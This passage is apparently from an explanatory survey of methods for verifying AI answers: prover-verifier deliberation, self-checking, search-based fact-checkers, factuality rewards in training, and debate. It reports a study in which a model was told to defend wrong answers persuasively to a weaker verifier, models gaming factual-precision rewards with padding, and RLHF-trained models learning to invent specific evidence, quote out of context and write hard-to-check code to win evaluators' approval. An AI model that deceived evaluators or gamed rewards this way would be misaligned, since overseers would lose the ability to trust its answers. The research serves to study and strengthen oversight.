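1. The *prover* chooses an option and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short argument.
2. The verifier accepts the case, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest.
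3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier hasn't decided after twelve turns, that counts as a rejection.
4. The system gives the answer only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

In the main test, Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the verifier. A stricter version required at least one challenge before Haiku could accept an answer. The table compares both versions with two alternatives. In one, Sonnet played both roles within a single response. The other gave an answer only if eight separate Sonnet attempts all agreed. J is calculated from the published percentages.

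| Method on GPQA Diamond | Model calls | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Accuracy of the rest | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet checks itself | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 0.19 |
| Haiku as verifier | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 0.32 |
| Haiku, at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 0.41 |
| Eight attempts agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 0.42 |

The answers Haiku accepted were right far more often than the rest. But agreement among eight attempts was more accurate than the stricter version and covered more questions. The deliberation's main advantage here is that it needs fewer calls.

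The two methods are more useful together. Sonnet's eight attempts agreed on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. The stricter version of the deliberation withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers, along with 27 of the 130 right ones. Accuracy was 96.3% on the 107 questions that passed both tests. Haiku therefore caught errors that Sonnet made consistently, which repeated sampling can't reveal. Requiring agreement among more than eight attempts might have raised accuracy as much, but Sedoc and colleagues didn't test this.

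With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the accepted answers were 97.6% accurate but covered only 43% of the questions. The system withheld 113 answers, about 71 of them correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.4% of all questions correctly, which left little room for a verifier to improve accuracy. A small Gemini verifier accepted answers that were 97.3% accurate, but the answers it rejected were still 90.7% accurate.

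### Questions beyond the verifier

Haiku didn't know enough to be a useful verifier on HLE. Sonnet answered only 20.1% of 513 multiple-choice questions correctly. Of the answers Haiku accepted, 15.2% were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval clearly wasn't evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all.

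A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better. Accepted answers were 59.0% accurate, compared with 31.0% for the rest, but about two in five accepted answers were still wrong. Accepted answers were 76.7% accurate in mathematics and 33.3% in physics. In engineering, accepted answers were less accurate than the rest (31.2% against 55.6%), although there were only 25 questions.

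Sedoc and colleagues claim that the method "knows when it cannot be trusted", because the gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers shrinks when questions are too hard for the verifier. But nobody can calculate that gap without the answer key. On new questions, users would know only that Haiku had accepted 31% of Sonnet's answers.

### When the prover defends a wrong answer

In all these tests, the prover argued for the answer it had selected as correct. The same three researchers, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, tested a dishonest prover in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which is mainly a mathematical study of how a person could check a model's claims.

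An *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover and accepts its claim only if enough checks succeed. It should accept true claims with high probability and false ones with low probability, whatever the prover says. Suppose that a false claim passes each check with probability at most q when the person carries it out correctly, and the person does so with probability at least c. Then the chance that the claim passes n checks is at most

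(1 − c × (1 − q))ⁿ

For example, a quick random test for the product of two large tables of numbers exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Five such tests by a careful person reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3%. Weak checks have to be repeated many more times. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time, with c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 successful checks to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%.

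In both examples, q is known. When Haiku questions an argument about chemistry, nobody knows the chance that its question would expose a mistake, and a clever prover might raise q by answering persuasively. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover the deliberations between models, for which they report only how often the verifier was fooled.

Sonnet was given the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, wasn't told about this and accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second run, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%), an increase that could be due to chance.

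These rates look reassuring, but Sonnet's honest mistakes did at least as well. Zhang and colleagues also report how often the verifier accepted first answers that the prover never changed:

| Prover and verifier | Test | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 0.50 |
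| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 0.37 |

Haiku accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA Diamond, a higher rate than in either test of deliberate deception. The numbers are small, but question difficulty could plausibly explain the difference. The deliberate errors covered all 198 questions, including easy ones where Haiku could see that the answer was wrong, while the honest mistakes came from questions that Sonnet found hard. Zhang and colleagues did not run the deception test on HLE, where Haiku accepted about a third of Sonnet's honest mistakes.

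In the first row, 93.5% of accepted answers are correct, but the May paper reports 84.2% and 89.9% for the same two models. A single run of 198 questions therefore gives only a rough idea of how good a pair is.

Instructing a prover to deceive is a fairly weak test. Unlike a model in training, Sonnet had no chance to learn which arguments Haiku accepted, so training could push the rate well above 9%.

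### A model checking its own answer

The simplest verifier is the model that wrote the answer. Early attempts at self-correction appeared to work, but in some of them the model had help. Sedoc and colleagues point out that Reflexion, a well-known method, originally used the correct answer to tell the model when it had failed and should try again. Without such help, the results were poor. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and Zhang and colleagues cite another paper from that year that concluded nobody had reliably shown models correcting themselves on general tasks through prompting alone.

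Newer models still have the problem. When Sonnet 4.6 played both prover and verifier in one response, it accepted every answer unless the instructions required at least one challenge. With that requirement, J was 0.19. Sonnet's approval of its own work was weak evidence that it was right, and Haiku, a smaller model, judged the same kind of answer more accurately.

Haiku had two advantages over Sonnet, though. It was a different model, and it saw only the finished case for the answer, while Sonnet had just written that case in the same response. Testing a second copy of Sonnet in a separate conversation would show which advantage matters more. If the separation matters more, developers could improve self-checking simply by running the check in a new conversation.

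Sedoc and colleagues also tried Reflexion without access to the correct answers, using a second attempt by Sonnet to decide whether the first was reliable. The method marked 93% of the answers as stable, but these were only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Sonnet usually chose the same option twice, whether it was right or wrong.

Self-checking can help in principle. In Davidson and colleagues' test, GPT 5.4 could often recognise a basketball score that it couldn't recall. But when a model has learned something false about chemistry, it relies on the same false information to check its answer. It needs new information, such as a test result or a source, to have a good chance of catching the error.

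### Right verdict, wrong reason

All the figures in this section count only verdicts, so a verifier that rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary mistake gets the same credit as one that finds the real mistake. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to correct the answer, though not to a system that only selects answers. A verifier that rejects answers for bad reasons may well also fail when the errors change.

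*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets that separate the two cases. For GPQA Diamond, experts wrote step-by-step solutions, some correct and some with a deliberate flaw, and 382 of these passed a check for reliability. A second dataset has 222 reliable solutions to medical exam questions. A model wrote these solutions and experts described their errors, so the mistakes are closer to those a critic would meet in practice.

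The critic first labels a solution correct or flawed. If the solution is flawed, another model compares the critic's explanation with the expert's. For the GPQA solutions, the critic has to identify the first error.

A critic that finds no errors can still score well on the first task. Recchia and colleagues use F1, which combines precision and recall, and treat "correct" as the positive verdict. If half of the solutions are correct, a critic that approves everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. It would score zero on the second task. The second score covers only flawed solutions, so it doesn't count false alarms. A critic needs to do well on both tasks before its objections deserve much trust.

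Some arguments reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For programming problems, Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but don't identify its actual errors, and tested whether models could say what was wrong with them. They report that models' ability to find flaws varied across the datasets, and suggest using the models that do poorly on a dataset as stand-ins for human judges who know less than the AI they supervise. Their tests used models from 2024 and 2025, the strongest of which were OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

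In their surgery dataset, experts marked each of the 2,282 reliable sentences as correct or flawed, so researchers can count both the flawed sentences a critic catches and the correct ones it leaves alone. The second count wasn't possible for errors in scientific papers.

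## Long factual answers: verifiers that can look things up

Researchers can check an exam answer against a key, but a biography or a research report contains dozens of statements, and most of them have no key. The facts behind many of these statements are recorded somewhere, so a verifier with a search engine can look them up instead of relying on its memory or on how convincing the text sounds.

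### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most of these verifiers split an answer into short claims, retrieve documents about each one, and ask a model whether the documents support it. They then report

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug works, and a chatbot replies: "In the main trial, 80% of patients who took the drug recovered within a week. None of them had serious side effects. The regulator approved the drug in 2021." That makes three claims. If the verifier finds support for the first and third but not the second, factual precision is 2/3, or 67%. Each step can go wrong:

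| Step | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| Splitting | The second claim becomes "The drug has no serious side effects", which is broader and may be false |
| Retrieving | The search finds a press release that leaves out two serious reactions |
| Judging | The trial report confirms the second claim, but in a table missing from the retrieved excerpt, so the verifier marks a true claim as unsupported |
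| Adding up | All three claims are true, but 80% of the patients on a placebo recovered too |

In the last case the answer scores 100%, and the reader will probably believe the drug works. The fault is an omission, the kind of error that critics of clinical notes and scientific papers also tended to miss.

Splitting can also distort the score even when every claim accurately reflects the text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, split a sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with versatile talent into seven claims, including "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer". If Kwok weren't a singer, that single mistake would count several times. Two programs that split a text differently can therefore give it different scores, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Generic splitting also often drops words that show how certain a claim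 is or who made it, according to *CREDENCE* (2026).

The best-known early method, FActScore (2023), checked biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) searches the web for each claim (described in *ElementCheck*, 2026). VeriScore (2024) extracts only the claims that can be verified. Researchers still use all three, often as the reward when training models.

### How often verifiers agree with experts

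These methods work poorly on specialist material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 621 sentences from 15 long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. Experts had labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported by the scientific literature. The paper also introduces a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, asks follow-up questions about their details, and searches again if it finds too little evidence.

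The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

| Verifier (underlying model) | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore (GPT-4.1) | 52.5% | 37.0% | about 23% | 0.14 |
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 20% | 0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 78% | 0.21 |
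| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 24% | 0.64 |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 20% | 0.72 |

About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that approved everything would have been more accurate than SAFE or VeriScore. Both read short excerpts from search results and tended to reject a claim when they found nothing relevant. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool, made the opposite mistake and accepted sources only loosely related to the claim. DeepFact-Eval avoids both problems but costs $1.16 per claim. A version that checks ten related claims together costs $0.21 and is 76.3% accurate.

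Experts found the task hard too. The team asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, 120 of which contained planted errors. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, while rejecting every one would have scored 84%. They missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors.

The experts did much better when they reviewed a verifier's verdict along with its evidence. After three rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first round, the verifier was right on 40 claims that the experts had got wrong, and they corrected 32 of them. It was wrong on 23 claims that they had got right, and misled them on only 4. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. The experts resisted wrong verdicts better than the physicians resisted flawed advice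 from ChatGPT, perhaps because the experts could inspect the evidence and knew that hidden tests affected their pay.

DeepFact-Eval's scores in the table are probably too high, because the experts had accepted some of its proposed revisions to the labels. On two older collections of claims, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues raise these estimates to 94.7% and 93.0% after examining the disagreements, many of which they attribute to faulty or ambiguous labels. But examining only the disagreements can raise the score and never lower it, because it misses every case where the verifier and the label agree but are both wrong.

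### A public accuracy figure for Google

At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, used a verifier to check the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The test used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions from OpenAI. According to the newspaper's 2026 article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

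According to Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's HallOumi++ judged whether the cited sources supported each claim. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess fully, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The 91% measures only the answer to the question, so an overview that got a date right but added a false detail would still count as right.

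Webb also compares the two Gemini versions on the same 158 questions. The share of overviews with a right answer rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were right but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The second pair of figures are shares of all 158 overviews, but the newspaper and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* present them as shares of the correct answers, which would be about 42% and 60%.

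In a statement quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors, and that the questions were unlike what people search for. The last complaint is fair, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, yet the newspaper applied the error rate to all of Google's searches to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by no more than about three points, so errors in the answer key probably matter less.

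The effect of a mistaken verifier can be calculated:

reported accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false-acceptance rate

If GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5% of the right answers and made no other mistakes, a reported 91% would mean a true accuracy of 95.8%. If it instead accepted 5% of the wrong answers, the true figure would be 90.5%. Wrong rejections change the result more because most of the answers are right. GPT-5 was also given the expected answer, which makes large errors less likely.

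HallOumi++ had a harder task. The overviews contained about three claims each, and one rejected claim meant an overview didn't count as fully supported. If HallOumi++ independently rejected 5% of supported claims, it would wrongly fail 14% of fully supported overviews. Assuming no false acceptances, the true share of fully supported overviews would then be about 45%, not the reported 39%. Oumi hand-checked a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found a false-negative rate of about 3% and no false positives. This is reassuring, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate of several percent.

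### When a real source doesn't support the claim

An unsupported claim may still be true, because Oumi checked only the passages that Google linked to and the evidence may have been elsewhere on the same page. But a reader who follows the link can't confirm the claim from that passage.

Lawyers need to check separately whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the claim. Suppose a model drafts a brief that cites a court decision for the rule that a landlord must repair a lift within a week. A program can look up the citation in a database of cases. If the case doesn't exist, the lawyer knows something is wrong without relying on a critic's judgement. If it does exist, someone still has to read it to find out whether the court adopted the rule, rejected it, or merely mentioned that one party had argued for it. A later court may also have overruled the decision, so the brief could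 describe the case accurately and still be wrong about the law.

Research reports have the same problem. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish invented references from real ones that a report misattributes, and warn that a cited source may itself be outdated or disputed. Their verifiers therefore search the wider literature as well as the cited source. Checking that references exist will presumably catch fewer errors as models get better at finding real ones, so verifiers will more often have to interpret what they read.

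### Training for factual precision

A model rewarded for factual precision, the share of its claims that are correct, can raise its score without giving better answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models at Meta learned to write shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well created another loophole, because models could add true statements that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and added a long list of true statements about immigration law.

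The team then settled on a reward with three parts. If an answer makes T claims and VeriScore finds that F of them are supported, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail and the third is meant to reward relevance. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with different weights and tested each version on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's:

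| Reward used in training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

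The version with the highest factual precision did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general facts that were true but less relevant.

Training on precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed in this experiment, possibly because the extra 1 in the denominator already favours longer answers. An answer with one correct claim scores 1/2, while an answer with ten correct claims scores 10/11.

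The relevance term stopped most of the padding, but it adds a second critic that the policy could learn to exploit. The team used different models for training and testing to reduce this risk, though both relied on VeriScore's method. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked whether the answers had become more accurate, citing an estimated cost of $4 to check each answer by hand.

Other groups also add terms to the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual score with a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives credit only when every claim is supported, then subtracts penalties for format and information density.

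Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried to avoid such combinations. Their verifier reads the whole answer alongside retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A second term discourages the model from moving too far from its original version. Training Qwen3-8B this way cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%. They report that the model made about as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when they trained it on VeriScore instead.

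The all-or-nothing reward can still favour shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with three claims earns the reward 73% of the time and one with ten claims only 35% of the time. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always passes. That is useful on short questions. The trained model answered them wrongly 27.6% of the time, down from 60.6%, and kept its accuracy when told to guess. For long answers, the penalty for moving away from the original model limits how brief or evasive the trained model can become. The researchers also stopped training if a score on any general test dropped by more than 10%, which may also have helped prevent this.

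This verifier looks only for contradictions, so it would accept an invented detail that no document mentions. The team retrieved the documents for each question in advance, based on an existing good answer, so the documents would be particularly unlikely to contradict an invention on some other subject. The team also tested with a separate claim-by-claim verifier, which should expose some of these inventions. VeriScore, by contrast, gives no credit for a true claim if it can't find support for it, so training on it can discourage a policy from stating obscure facts.

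### RLAC: checking the likeliest error

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, and a verifier may have to check thousands of biographies during training. RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), which first appeared in November 2025, reduces this work by training a critic to choose which claims to check. A biography has no errors if its least accurate claim is correct, so a critic that could always find that claim would make the other checks unnecessary.

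1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic names a claim that it thinks is wrong, the sentence it comes from, and a reason. It makes four such proposals per biography.
3. An external *validator* confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence, then uses FActScore's method to check it against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gains and the policy loses. If it is true, the policy gains and the critic loses.
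5. Training updates both models, and the next round begins.

A clever argument can't increase the critic's reward, because the validator checks only the claim. Training also made the critic's objections more specific. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic objected to the description of her as a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic objected to the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

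Wu and colleagues trained models on biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores the text without looking anything up. The results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies were:

| Training method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
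| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS. Its biographies contained 0.8 fewer incorrect claims but also 0.8 fewer correct ones, so the main gain on this test is the reduction in checks. That reduction doesn't account for the computation needed to train and run the critic. Over three training runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, so RLAC's advantage with that model is unlikely to be luck. On articles about medical conditions, RLAC scored 0.955 and FactTune-FS 0.945, and RLAC used 6.8 times fewer checks.

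ArmoRM, the reward model that looked nothing up, was less reliable. Training Qwen3-4B with it raised the number of correct claims in four-sentence biographies from 10.1 to 14.5, but also raised the number of incorrect claims from 6.4 to 8.7.

FActScore produced all of these scores and also supplied the verdicts in RLAC's training, so a false claim that it accepts would earn a reward in training and count as correct in the test. Telling how much of the improvement is real would require human fact-checkers or a verifier that uses sources other than Wikipedia. The verdicts clearly matter, because when Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, Qwen3-4B scored slightly worse than before training.

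They also tried freezing the critic while the policy kept learning. Qwen3-4B then scored 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached when the critic was trained too. But its biographies contained fewer correct claims: 17.8, compared with 21.6 when the critic was trained and 19.6 before any training. The policy had also learned to avoid the kinds of claim that the frozen critic questioned. By late in training, about 19% of the claims this critic flagged were false, compared with about 40% for the critic that kept learning. Since 17.5% of all the claims in the frozen-critic model's test biographies were false, the frozen critic's flags were by then probably little better than picking claims at random.

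## Reading comprehension: answers trained or argued to persuade a judge

RLAC's validator could look up each claim in Wikipedia. But someone checking a model's answer about a long document often has the document and no time to read it, so they rely partly on the model's description of it. If the model's reward depends on their approval, training may teach it to describe the document persuasively instead of accurately.

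Most experiments on this problem use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Several people with no time limit agreed on the right answer to each question, so researchers can compare what a judge accepts with what is correct. They usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing is right half the time.

### Approval and correctness

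In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more accurate or only better at winning approval. They distinguish three rewards:

- The *true reward* depends on whether the answer is right.
- The *human reward* depends on whether a person with limited time accepts it.
- The *training reward* is an automatic imitation of the human reward, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

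Developers train a model to score well with an automatic imitation of human judges, and hope that its answers also become more correct. To check this, they can usually measure only how people rate the answers. If confident statistics, for example, impress both people and the imitation, the model can get higher scores from both without answering more questions correctly.

For reading, the team tried two training rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

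The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward predicted a person's verdict (correlation 0.59) almost as well as another person's verdict did (0.63), and better than the full set of tests (0.49).

The trained models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, were small even for 2024. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more when they judged it correctly. The readers could consult the passage, but in three minutes they could read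 perhaps a fifth of it.

### More approval without more right answers

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

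Approval rose in all three experiments while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They put the model's accuracy with the general reward at about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than guessing.

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference comes from how the model presented its wrong answers, not from a change in which questions it got wrong.

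If half of the answers are right, Youden's index (J) is 1 minus twice the evaluators' error rate. On that assumption, J fell from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one, which means that evaluators in the second case had become more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators could explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

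### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but that evidence was more relevant and included specific figures. It also quoted real fragments of the passage out of context, and its arguments were more coherent. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the made-up statistics seemed to support it.

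The programs changed in a similar way. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let evaluators find the bug easily. The trained model used fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

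An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance on the models from this study. Earlier researchers had built a similar detector that was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model they had deliberately trained to sabotage programs.

### Training on the true reward

The team then repeated the training with the true reward, which the reading model earned only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness now rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

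This control suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, because the training method was otherwise the same. If reinforcement learning made a model's writing more convincing regardless of the reward, people should have accepted many more wrong answers from this version too. The control also shows that the training could improve accuracy when the reward depended on accuracy.

The reading half of the control is limited, though, because the true reward ignored the model's explanation, so nothing pushed the explanation to become clearer or more persuasive. Evaluators found many of these explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The true reward prevented much of the harm, but it didn't teach the model to explain a right answer well.

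### Was the reading experiment realistic?

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study but found serious problems in its code. The reward models scored arguments about a story without having access to the story. The model being trained was given only the story's opening, roughly a tenth of an average passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the questions. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

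They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the choice of model or prompts.

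The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that shortening inputs is common outside the richest labs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The two teams broadly agree on the mechanism, since the control also points to the reward as the cause. They disagree about whether ordinary training has this flaw, and the team raising the criticism has the better case, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would let it read them. The reading results are poor evidence about normal training, but they show what can happen when the model can't find the truth and the reward can't detect it. An AI critic that scores clinical notes without the consultation transcript would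 be in much the same position as the reward model.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their rerun. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and we don't know whether people would find those errors easier or harder to catch than before. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reading experiment or the programming one. The programming model was given shortened versions of about a third of the problems, and its programs had a tight length limit, which may have encouraged dense code. These flaws are less severe than the missing stories, so the programming result, a rise in evaluators' errors from 31.3% to 45.7%, is probably sounder.

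### One advocate or two

Models can also try to persuade a judge without being trained to, if they are told which answer to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested two arrangements using QuALITY's science-fiction stories. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can question the model. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers over three rounds.

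The judges could not see the story, but the advocates could read it and quote from it. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The advocates in the main comparison were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 60% | 48% |
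| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | about 89% (from an earlier study) | 92.5% |

In consultancy, J was 0.56 for human judges but only 0.08 for model judges, so a model judge's approval of a consultant's answer was almost no evidence that the answer was correct. In debate, J was 0.76 for human judges and 0.52 for model judges.

The results with human judges may overstate how well both methods work, because the team started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Still, debate brought these judges close to the accuracy of readers who had the whole text.

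### Why an opponent helps

Suppose a question asks whether a ship's captain knew that his cargo was dangerous. A consultant arguing that he didn't can quote the passage where he is shocked by an exploding crate. The quotation is genuine, and the judge can't know that the captain read a warning label ten pages earlier. If the judge asks whether there is any evidence that he knew, the consultant may evade the question. In a debate, the other model has read the same story and can win by quoting the passage about the label.

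The judges' errors fit this explanation. When Khan and colleagues read the transcripts that had misled human judges, they found that judges in consultancy most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant defending a wrong answer. In debate, judges most often went wrong because the model defending the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting judges ask questions during a debate made no difference to their accuracy, perhaps because the opposing debater was already raising the points that mattered.

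The team also made the advocates more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, this lowered its accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so a consultant had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, both sides improved, but the side with the right answer improved more, presumably because the story contained better evidence for it.

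That result is encouraging for training models on a judge's approval, because the same pressure to persuade had opposite effects depending on whether an opponent could reply. However, picking the best of 16 arguments applies much weaker pressure than training does. The models had also been through training that favours honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

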